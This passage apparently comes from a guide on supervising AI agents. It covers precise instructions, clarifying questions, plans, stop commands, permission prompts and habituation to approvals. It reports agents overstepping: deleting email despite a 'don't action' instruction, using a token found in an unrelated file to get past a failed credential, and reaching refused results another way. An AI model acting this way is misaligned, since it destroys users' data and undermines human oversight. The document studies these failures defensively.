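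An instruction to change a shared system needs to identify the target and limit how the agent may change it. An instruction to silence the alert named "disk-test" identifies the target exactly, but the agent could still follow it by editing the rule for every disk alert.

If an instruction leaves out the target, the agent can sometimes find it by searching, for instance when only one folder has the right name. The agent is much less likely to discover a constraint that the user hasn't written down anywhere, such as a promise to a colleague not to move her files before Friday.

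### Rewriting a clean-up request

Requests to tidy up are risky because they invite deletion without saying what to delete. Ji and colleagues cite a news report about a man who asked Claude to "organize" his wife's computer and lost her family photos. The following office example is invented. The manager writes:

> Please clean up the old reports on the shared drive. We're running out of space.

"Clean up" might mean delete, compress, rename or sort into folders. "Old" might mean last year's reports, drafts that have since been replaced, or anything nobody has opened for months. The remark about space makes deletion seem most likely. The user didn't specify how much space to free, so the agent has no clear point at which to stop.

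The left-hand column of the table, read from top to bottom, is a safer instruction.

| New line | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| "Move files as described below. Do not delete anything." | The agent takes "clean up" to mean delete. If it now picks a wrong file, someone can move the file back. |
| "Move only the PDF files directly inside Reports/2025/Drafts. Ignore its subfolders." | The agent chooses its own meaning of "old" and acts on final reports, or on another year. |
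| "Leave any file named in Reports/keep-list.xlsx." | The agent guesses which drafts still matter, or relies on an outdated list it finds elsewhere. |
| "Put the files in Reports/To delete. When every other draft is there, send me a list of what you moved and stop." | The agent keeps looking for ways to free up space after the intended job is done. |
| "Do not open, change or move anything else on the drive, and do not change anyone's access." | The agent reads confidential folders, or tidies files that nobody mentioned. |
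| "If a file will not move, leave it where it is and tell me." | The agent works around an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file. |

The new version frees no space by itself, because the files stay on the same drive. The manager has to look through the "To delete" folder and empty it herself. This takes a few minutes, but the agent never performs the one step that would be hard to reverse.

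If she doesn't know the drive well enough to name the folder, she can split the job in two. She first asks the agent to list the folders that contain drafts, with their sizes and dates, and to change nothing. She then writes the instruction using the exact names from the list. A mistake in the first job destroys nothing, but the job can still expose confidential file names, so she should limit where the agent may look.

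Not every request needs this much effort. "Delete everything in Downloads/temp" is enough for a folder of temporary downloads that nobody needs, because it states the action and the target, and a mistake within the folder would do little harm. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents given realistic requests, similarly concludes that users need not write full reports for every programming job. It advises them to state the desired behaviour when asking for a bug fix and the motivation when asking for a new feature.

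Even a clear instruction can fail, as it did for the developer who lost 48,000 files. The manager therefore still needs a backup and, preferably, an agent account that can write only to the Reports folder.

### Why people leave information out

Including a folder's name in an instruction takes little skill, but people leave it out because they do not realise that the agent needs it. Research on inexperienced users suggests that such omissions cause more trouble than poor phrasing.

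*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw examples of what a short program should produce and described the program in words. A model then wrote the code, and the testing platform reported whether it worked. For each problem, the researchers listed the facts that successful prompts tended to contain. One student, for instance, explained how to add up a grocery bill with sales tax but did not say that the total should have two decimal places. The code failed its tests until the student added this.

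Students' final prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time when they contained every fact on the list, and 40 percent of the time when one or more facts were missing. Wording mattered much less. The researchers replaced the students' informal terms with standard technical ones and found no reliable improvement, although some wrong terms did harm, such as "set" for what programmers call a list.

Many students tried to solve the problem by rephrasing the prompt. Some fell into loops where their edits led back to the same wrong result. Three quarters of the edits in these loops only reworded facts already in the prompt or changed their level of detail, yet most of the loops involved missing facts. Students who entered a loop had often misjudged the cause, and they eventually solved the problem 30 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who did not. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024),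 in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, found that beginners struggled to write and edit prompts. According to Lucchetti and colleagues, the students in that research saw technical vocabulary as a major barrier.

The students wrote their prompts in early 2023 for a model that is now obsolete, so a current model would probably succeed more often. But better phrasing can't supply a fact the user left out.

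*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes how 16 people used an assistant to get help with software such as PowerPoint and Excel. Ten began with a general "how to" question, as they would with a search engine. Only the two who broke the task into parts got the answers they wanted. Some participants saw no need for guidance on writing prompts because they thought it was quicker to keep trying.

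Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people add when they reword a request. They collected two weeks of requests from three junior researchers to an agent that searches the literature and writes reports, then selected conversations in which the researchers reworded a request after seeing an answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of original and final requests, the final version added information. Of those 176, 45 percent added scope, such as a period or place, 37 percent added precise terms, and 33 percent added preferences about the answer. The sample is tiny and excludes requests that worked the first time, so it shows what kinds of information people leave out, but not how often. When an agent acts on files, scope also determines where it should stop.

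People who see a bad result do not always know what to add to their instructions. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) gives the example of a user who dislikes that a chatbot did not introduce itself. The user has to turn this complaint into a requirement that the chatbot introduce itself at the start and state what it can help with. Similarly, the user of an agent has to turn "it touched the wrong files" into a rule about which files the agent may touch.

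Experience with computers does not remove the difficulty. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people who are not AI experts try and fail to design prompts. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a review of later research, concludes that prompting is fragile even for sophisticated users, because people find it hard to picture how a model will interpret their words.

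Software could help by prompting users for the missing parts. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using the OpenClaw agent, points out that users have to define a policy that sets which actions the agent may take, under what conditions and with how much independence. Current agents offer no visual or interactive way to express this policy. A form with fields for the target and for what the agent must not touch would remind users to consider both, but they would still have to know what to enter.

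### Whether better models will infer the rest

One objection is that this effort will soon be unnecessary. People often give each other vague instructions, and a capable assistant works out what they mean. Models have improved quickly, and neither UnderSpecBench nor AM-Bench tested the strongest ones. Huang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to polish their paper but did not test it.

Some evidence supports this view. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, took 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and left some out of the prompts. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement almost every time. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, did so more often than a smaller open model. Real users also seem to succeed most of the time. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, identifies "vague requesters" as one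 type of user, and a language model gave 87.5 percent of all sessions a success rating of 50 or higher. But the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps correcting the agent, so part of that success came from the users. The ratings also measured whether the agent fulfilled the request, not whether it damaged anything else.

Models are better at inferring what most users want than what a particular situation requires. Yang and colleagues found that models met 70.7 percent of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9 percent of those that apply under particular conditions, such as including a weather warning in travel advice. Constraints on agents are often conditional too. For example, the exception in "Move the drafts, except those the auditors have asked for" depends on a fact about one office in one month.

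More capable models also did not reliably guess better in AM-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with full information, but they ranked fourth and fifth on average across the six incomplete versions. This ranking partly reflects how the test treats unanswered questions and rules the agent has never seen. Even so, a deployer cannot assume the agent that does best on clear instructions will also do best on vague ones.

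Agents may also fill gaps in an instruction without any sign of it. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions before giving them to three research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. The agents drew more on assumptions learned in training, and their answers met the original need less well. Their citations remained about as accurate as before, so a reader who checked only the sources would have missed the problem.

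A stronger model will probably find more clues about what the user wants. It might read the retention policy, notice that two folders have similar names, and ask which one the user means. But it can't find a clue that nobody has recorded, and even a high rate of correct guesses may be too low for irreversible actions. If an office gives an agent 20 vague deletion requests a week and the agent guesses the right target 19 times out of 20, it will delete the wrong thing about once a week.

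Users should not try to state everything either. Yang and colleagues found that a model's performance could fall by 19 percent as they put more requirements into one prompt, and the smaller model's performance fell most. Current models may handle longer lists, but users also have limited time. They can usually leave out format, tone and the usual method of doing the job. They should state the facts that only they know and the limits that, if broken, would cause damage they could not repair.

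Recurring jobs need more care, because the agent may stop meeting an unstated requirement when the developer updates the model. Yang and colleagues found that large drops in performance after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update made OpenAI's GPT-4o 48 percent less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

Teams often keep their recurring requirements in an instruction file that the harness loads at the start of each job. The user then doesn't have to remember them, but the file itself may be flawed. Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 files of one common type, in which over 99 percent had at least one recognised defect, and they report that teams rarely validate such files. A deployer can validate a file by keeping a few typical jobs, with harmless copies of the data, and rerunning them whenever the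 file or the model changes.

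## Noticing a misunderstanding before it does damage

Before an agent finishes a task, the user may see its questions, its plan and a running record of its actions. Any of these can reveal a misunderstanding in time to correct it. But the agent may misunderstand without asking anything, or write a good plan and then not follow it.

### Why agents ask about some gaps and not others

An agent notices a gap in its instructions most easily when the gap leaves a required value missing from the next tool call. To move a file, for example, the agent has to supply a file name. If a search finds three candidates, the obvious question is which one the user meant, and the user can answer it in a word.

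A vague aim is harder to notice than a missing detail, because a request like "Tidy up the folder" is consistent with dozens of next steps. An unstated limit is harder still to notice, because the instruction seems complete without it. That fits the AM-Bench result, in which agents finished as many jobs without the constraints as with them. Even when a detail is obviously missing, an agent may not ask about it. In UnderSpecBench, agents usually picked a plausible target and acted.

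*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) points out that a single confidence score mixes doubt about whether the next action is right with doubt about whether the request is complete. An agent looking for "a shirt" may be confident about the one it has found, because any shirt fits the request. Matsnev had models rate the two doubts separately at every step, and the software sent the user a question whenever doubt about the request passed a threshold.

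The test used simulated household tasks, half of them missing a necessary detail. Performance was measured by F1, a score that falls both when an agent misses an incomplete request and when it asks an unnecessary question. Averaged over five models, the separate ratings raised F1 by 73 percent compared with a single confidence rating.

### How much an agent recovers by asking

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of clarifying questions in long jobs. The researchers used tasks that agents could already do at least partly: 13 office jobs in a simulated company, 75 code repairs and 100 tasks using connected tools. A language model split each instruction into pieces, then rated how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces at a time to produce 285 incomplete instructions. In one payroll job, for example,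 the instruction still named the attendance and salary files but no longer told the agent to calculate each employee's earnings.

Trial runs showed which missing details made every attempt fail, which ones made only some attempts fail, and which ones agents reliably filled in themselves. The study then compared agents that could not ask questions with agents that could. A second language model played the user. It had the missing details and answered only questions about them.

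The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged across the models.

| Type of task | Full instruction | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office jobs | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Code repairs | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The connected-tools row gives the cleanest comparison, because each task there had exactly one incomplete version. Asking recovered 29 of the 52 percentage points lost. These figures also overstate how well the agents would perform for a user who runs a job once and cannot discard two bad attempts.

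Recovery was incomplete partly because agents asked too few questions or none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at least one question in 79 percent of its runs on office jobs but in only 11 percent of its runs on code repairs. When a language model graded the questions, the most common fault was packing several into one. A user can easily answer the first part of such a question and overlook the rest.

GPT-5.2 asked questions more often than any other model, but its silence was still weak evidence that it had understood. On office jobs, it asked in 74 percent of runs where the gap in the instructions was fatal and in 58 percent of runs where agents could fill the gap themselves, so it stayed silent in 26 and 42 percent. If both kinds of gap were equally common, its silence would lower a user's estimate of the chance of a fatal gap only from 50 percent to 38 percent (26 ÷ (26 + 42)). This calculation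 is rough because the second group contained just 15 instructions.

Vague wording did more harm than missing information. In a separate test on 233 altered office instructions, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6 percent when the researchers deleted information and 19.2 percent when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads the agent to make a wrong assumption confidently, while a deletion may show it that something is missing. A user who has forgotten a file's name should therefore say so rather than write "the file".

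The figures exclude one dangerous kind of omission. If an instruction to find all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, it becomes a valid instruction to find all users. The researchers discarded such cases because an agent could complete the new task without knowing that anything was missing. If the verb were "delete", the agent would delete every account and have no reason to ask first.

### Making questions costly

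Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how available the user was. They ran it 300 times under each condition on the connected-tools tasks. Without any questions, it passed 39.3 percent of the intermediate checks.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 186 | 62.6% |
| Waiting beside the agent, which must not guess | 266 | 64.9% |
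| Doing other work but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| A busy executive, to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |

The agent asked the busy executive a third fewer questions than the user in the first row, and its pass rate on the checks was 6.6 points lower. Some of the questions it didn't ask must have mattered. The agent was also allowed to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so it had to decide which details were minor. A user who writes "don't bother me with details" gives an agent the same permission.

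At the other extreme, telling the agent that the user was waiting led it to ask 80 more questions for a gain of 2.3 points. That gain is too small to justify the extra questions for a report that someone can redo, but it may justify them before a payment or a deletion.

### Training agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when necessary doesn't make it selective. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) let a small model either answer questions about financial tables or ask the user for clarification. It asked for clarification on 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones. They then trained it with two rewards. One measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. The other favoured asking about ambiguous questions and penalised asking about clear ones.

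After training, the model asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26 percent of the clear ones. If the two kinds were equally common, 15 percent of the questions it didn't ask about would be ambiguous, down from 53 percent before training. Its silence would then be useful evidence that a question is clear, at least for questions of this kind.

So far, the gains are smaller for agents that take actions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to ask questions on an agent's behalf in simulated customer service. This raised the success rate by 3.7 percent on average and added only 0.3 steps per task. When they instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be good, average success fell below the rate with no questions, so a question that sounds sensible may not recover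 any useful information.

Their model also waits until a tool call has returned its result before deciding whether to ask the user a question, which is too late if the call deleted something. Both studies used simulated users who knew what they wanted, but a real user may not know the answer.

### Why a sensible plan can mislead

A plan lets the user check the agent's understanding before anything changes, and having to write one can also lead the agent to ask questions. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 80 percent of its runs on office tasks when it had to plan first, compared with 73 percent otherwise. Many of the extra questions were unnecessary, though. On tasks where agents could fill in the missing information themselves, the share of runs with questions rose from 58 to 88 percent.

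*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study from the human-computer interaction conference CHI, tested how people's involvement in planning and execution affected their trust and the results. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

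The agents did well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out when necessary. But participants easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely seemed plausible. The payments were simulated, so people might be more careful with their own money. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat approving a plan as a substitute for watching the agent execute it.

A plan describes actions in general terms, but the damage usually depends on details. The developer who lost 48,000 files would have found "Clear the test area and rebuild it" sensible, because a plan that general would not have mentioned the junctions. A reader can judge whether the steps make sense together, but not whether the agent will choose the right folder when it carries them out.

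The agent also writes its plan before it meets most of the obstacles. A plan for the PocketOS job would not have mentioned the token, because the agent looked for one only after a credential failed. Unless the harness checks each tool call against the approved plan, the agent can depart from the plan without anyone's consent.

Small errors also accumulate. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, who warned that a system that is 95 percent accurate on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors were independent and the agent never corrected one, it would get all 20 steps right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). This is a simplified worst case, since agents do correct some of their mistakes, but it shows how an agent can start with a correct plan and still produce a wrong result.

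An agent's plan is easier to check when it is specific. The user has little to disagree with in "Archive old mail", but can compare "Move 212 messages dated before 1 January to Archive and delete none" with the mailbox and later with what the agent does.

### The inbox that Summer Yue could not save from her phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, noticed an agent's mistake as it happened but could not stop it in time. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She had asked OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini at home, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email anyway. It first searched the inbox, then issued commands to delete everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list.

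Yue wrote that her inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, and that the agent lost her original instruction during it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a job grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing the older parts with a summary. A summary of the work so far can easily omit an instruction not to do something, because following that instruction produces no action to report.

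This is Yue's own diagnosis, and there may have been a second cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but might have missed something.

She had used the same procedure on a small test inbox for weeks and called her confidence in it a "rookie mistake". That inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so even months of success there would not have exposed the problem.

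Her attempts to stop the agent failed for a separate reason. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". A text message could make the harness end a job only if the whole message matched an entry on a short list. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a code change, shows the list just before the change. It contained six words ("stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt"), and the harness also recognised the command "/stop".

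None of Yue's messages matched. If her version had the same list, "stop" alone would have worked, but "STOP OPENCLAW" would have been treated as ordinary conversation. Ordinary messages may also arrive too late. In OpenClaw's current documentation, *Command queue* explains that a message sent during a job normally reaches the model only after any running tool has finished. The default may have been different in February, but under this rule a single command that deletes messages in a loop would finish before the agent read the order to stop.

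Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes. Windows Central reports that she lost hundreds of emails, while Goldman says she lost her entire inbox.

OpenClaw (2026) released an update with more stop phrases within days, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's orders. The message must still match a listed phrase exactly, so "stop deleting my email" would not work. "Wait" is missing from the current list, so a user who learned the old words could send it and fail to stop the agent.

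Few users know more about AI safety than Yue, and her instruction was clear. But she had not limited the agent to read-only access, which would have made the lost instruction harmless, and she had not tested a way to stop it beforehand. The agent later told her it had saved a rule to seek approval first, but that rule is another written instruction that could also be lost.

### A procedure for starting and stopping a job

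The following steps take several minutes, so they are meant for jobs that could do lasting harm. For work that is easy to undo, making a backup takes less effort.

1. **Try the stop control.** Start a long but harmless job, such as summarising fifty documents, and stop it from the device you will be carrying. Products differ. Replit, a service for building software with an agent, has a Stop button that halts the agent immediately. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, pressing Ctrl+C first removes any messages waiting in the queue, one per press, and cancels the work only when the queue is empty. Anyone who types several frantic messages first will therefore take longer to stop it. Find a second method too, such as disconnecting the agent's account.

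2. **Have the agent look, then restate the job.** Let it examine the files without changing them. Then ask for the exact target, the number of items, what it will leave alone and what it will do if something blocks it. A restatement in the user's own words shows little, whereas names and counts that the agent had to look up can expose a misreading. If a manager expects about 40 drafts and the agent reports 412, they disagree about what a draft is.

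3. **Settle the irreversible steps before work starts.** Ask which steps the agent cannot undo, and tell it to raise any questions about them now. Answer every part, and add what it failed to ask. An agent that asks which folder to clear may not ask which files in that folder belong to someone else. Leave these steps until last, or do them yourself.

4. **Compare the actions with the restatement.** Watch most closely when the agent moves from reading to changing things. Stop it if it touches an object that wasn't in the restatement, looks for another password, or starts a command that will repeat until nothing is left. In a long job, ask it to restate the limits from time to time. OpenClaw's "/status" command shows how much of the context is in use, which gives some warning of compaction. If a limit has disappeared, stop the job and start a new session with the full instruction.

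5. **Stop first and ask questions afterwards.** Yue spent her first message asking for an explanation. Use the exact command or button, then check that nothing is still running, since OpenClaw has a separate command for ending background processes. Look at what has changed before allowing the agent to repair anything, because a hasty repair could overwrite files that someone could still recover.

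## Approving actions without approving everything

With a permission prompt, the agent waits for approval before it acts, so the user doesn't have to rush to stop it, as Yue failed to do in time. The user still has to answer correctly, though, and dangerous requests are rare enough that people get used to saying yes.

### What the user must know to answer a prompt

To answer a permission prompt well, a user needs to know what the action will do, which object it will affect, whether the task calls for it, and how much "allow" permits. The prompt often gives only part of this information. For example, a request to run tidy.py gives the script's name but may not show what the script will delete.

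An agent can also take the right kind of action on the wrong target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt to delete that job would have looked just like the user's request. To catch the mistake, the user would have had to check the job's full name or its owner.

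Some actions stay within the agent's permissions but go beyond the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also made unwanted changes to other projects.

An "allow" may cover one action, the rest of the session, or every similar future action. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" for commands that start Python has allowed almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and that many of those rules were this broad.

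Users also need to take care when refusing requests. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A refusal normally blocks only one action, and the agent may still be able to reach the same result another way, so a user who objects to the result should say so in a message. For example, telling the agent "Do nothing that needs my password" rules out more than refusing to let it read one password file.

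In the survey, 47.7 percent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, so the share who actually read carefully is probably lower.

### What a 93 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and warned that people who constantly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex, which may be true but cannot be established from an approval rate.

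Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of which are dangerous. The table compares three imaginary users.

| User | Requests refused | Approval rate | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70, including both dangerous ones | 93% | 2 of 2 |
| Ben | 70, all harmless | 93% | 0 of 2 |
| Chloe | 2, both dangerous | 99.8% | 2 of 2 |

Ana and Ben have the same approval rate, but Ben gives no protection. Chloe looks the most careless but does the job best, because she stops both dangerous actions without holding up any harmless ones. If nearly all requests are safe, a competent user should approve nearly all of them.

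Anthropic also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This suggests that people do say no when they have something they can judge, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants it revised.

Measuring whether users stop dangerous actions requires a test that plants one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

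The testers had no files of their own at risk, so people guarding their own work might do better. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for replacing prompts in its product. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and real oversteps can be harder to spot because they often resemble ordinary work. The exact rate will differ elsewhere, but a deployer would need strong evidence from its own users before assuming they catch most dangerous requests.

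### Why people stop noticing warnings

Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*. Security researchers measured it long before people had to supervise AI agents. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* reproduces the abstract of a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning.

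A person may recognise a warning at a glance and still obey it, so less brain activity need not lead to worse decisions. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore studied people's behaviour. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

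The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions: to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time, or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on this rule and were warned in the instructions that they could lose course credit for breaking it too often. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday, about a third of which listed a forbidden permission.

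Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87 percent of the forbidden apps at the start and 55 percent at the end. For a second group, the warning changed its appearance each time, for example through colour or animation. This group's rejection rate fell from 87 to 76 percent. Students were also more likely to obey a warning after a break of at least a day.

Vance and colleagues point out another possible cause of the decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Both causes probably affect people who use agents, since most of the actions they approve turn out to be harmless.

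The decline took about 70 warnings per student. Someone who uses a coding agent all day may see that many prompts by evening, so habituation could set in much faster. Varying the design of the prompts would help less than reducing their number, because even students whose warnings varied in design ended up installing almost a quarter of the forbidden apps.

The students, however, rejected 87 percent of forbidden apps at first, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. The students had a list of four things to refuse and could find those words on the screen. The testers had no list and had to recognise dangerous commands while doing something else. They may also have been used to such prompts before the study began. Repetition can explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent within a session, but fewer prompts would not necessarily have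 helped the testers recognise the 83 percent of dangerous commands they did not refuse early on. A deployer should also tell users which requests to refuse, in words that appear in the prompt.

### Monitoring or complacency

Many users eventually turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to examine how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 percent of them under full auto-approve, while the share was over 40 percent among users who had reached 750 sessions.

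More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Turns typically lasted about 45 seconds.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

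Anthropic suggests that users supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. One would expect this change to produce fewer approvals and more interruptions.

Alternatively, users may have become complacent, no longer checking because nothing bad has happened yet and interrupting for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting partly supports this. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which could include catching an overstep. But in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced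 users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The two trends are averages across users with similar experience, so the people who auto-approve may not be the same people who interrupt. Some users may watch closely while others have stopped watching.

Survey evidence suggests that at least some users are complacent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files. 67 percent of the other developers did the same, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

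Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom used more safeguards, as we would expect if experienced users replaced approval with other precautions. These developers were often less careful when approving actions. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. These findings are self-reported, and they cannot show that freedom or awareness causes carelessness. They also give little evidence of how well these developers watch an agent while it runs.

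Records of behaviour over time are better evidence, but they can be ambiguous too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. They also made 22 percent fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had apparently not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, approving more of it and commenting less would have been reasonable.

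To tell monitoring from complacency, researchers would need to know how often the agent overstepped, including when nobody noticed, and how many of those oversteps users caught. Suppose experienced users interrupt 90 turns out of 1,000, and the agent oversteps in 10. If they stop eight of the 10 oversteps in time, monitoring works well. If they stop only one, the other 89 interruptions may have improved the work but did not prevent damage.

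Researchers would also have to compare users with different amounts of experience on similar tasks and the same version of the agent, because a better agent gives users fewer oversteps to catch. Measuring the time between an overstep and the interruption would help too. Users who are watching should usually step in soon after the agent goes wrong, while those who have stopped watching will interrupt at times unrelated to its errors.

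### Comparing approval schemes

A deployer can choose among four main arrangements, or combine them.

| Scheme | What it asks of the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for everything | Understand every action, perhaps hundreds a day | Attention fades, or the user turns the prompts off |
| Prompt only for irreversible or far-reaching actions | Judge a few important actions well | A dangerous action is sorted as harmless, or the user approves it anyway |
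| Automatic screening | Decide the cases that the screening refers to them | The screening passes a harmful action that the user never sees |
| Sandbox without prompts | Choose what the agent gets, and check the result | The agent damages something inside, or has more access than the deployer realised |

Prompting for every action suits a short job that the user wants to follow step by step, but users tend to abandon it over longer periods. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A deployer who relies on these prompts may therefore lose them because users turn them off.

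*Prompting selectively* depends on having sorted actions by reversibility and reach, but it can remove most of the burden of approving them. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need approval for about eight, plus any that are reversible but far-reaching. The real number may differ because a model classified the calls without their full context. Selective prompting also suits the 65 percent of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

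Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee better answers. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned tasks.

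One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 60 percent of the unwanted ones. A second group decided on only 10, because a model had already allowed the other eight. Those 10 included all seven unwanted actions, yet this group blocked only 54 percent of them. Concentrating the prompts on suspicious actions did not make people stricter. But the session took about 11 minutes, too short to show the benefit of sparing someone hundreds of prompts over several weeks.

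A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" 81 percent of the time, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40 percent of unwanted actions. If an agent should never do something, the deployer should set that limit rather than expect users to.

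Yan counted an action as unwanted if the task did not require it, but some participants may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 88 percent of the group that decided on every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Deleting the timesheet is a clearer test. 35 percent of that group approved it, compared with 59 percent of those in the rule-writing group who received a prompt about it.

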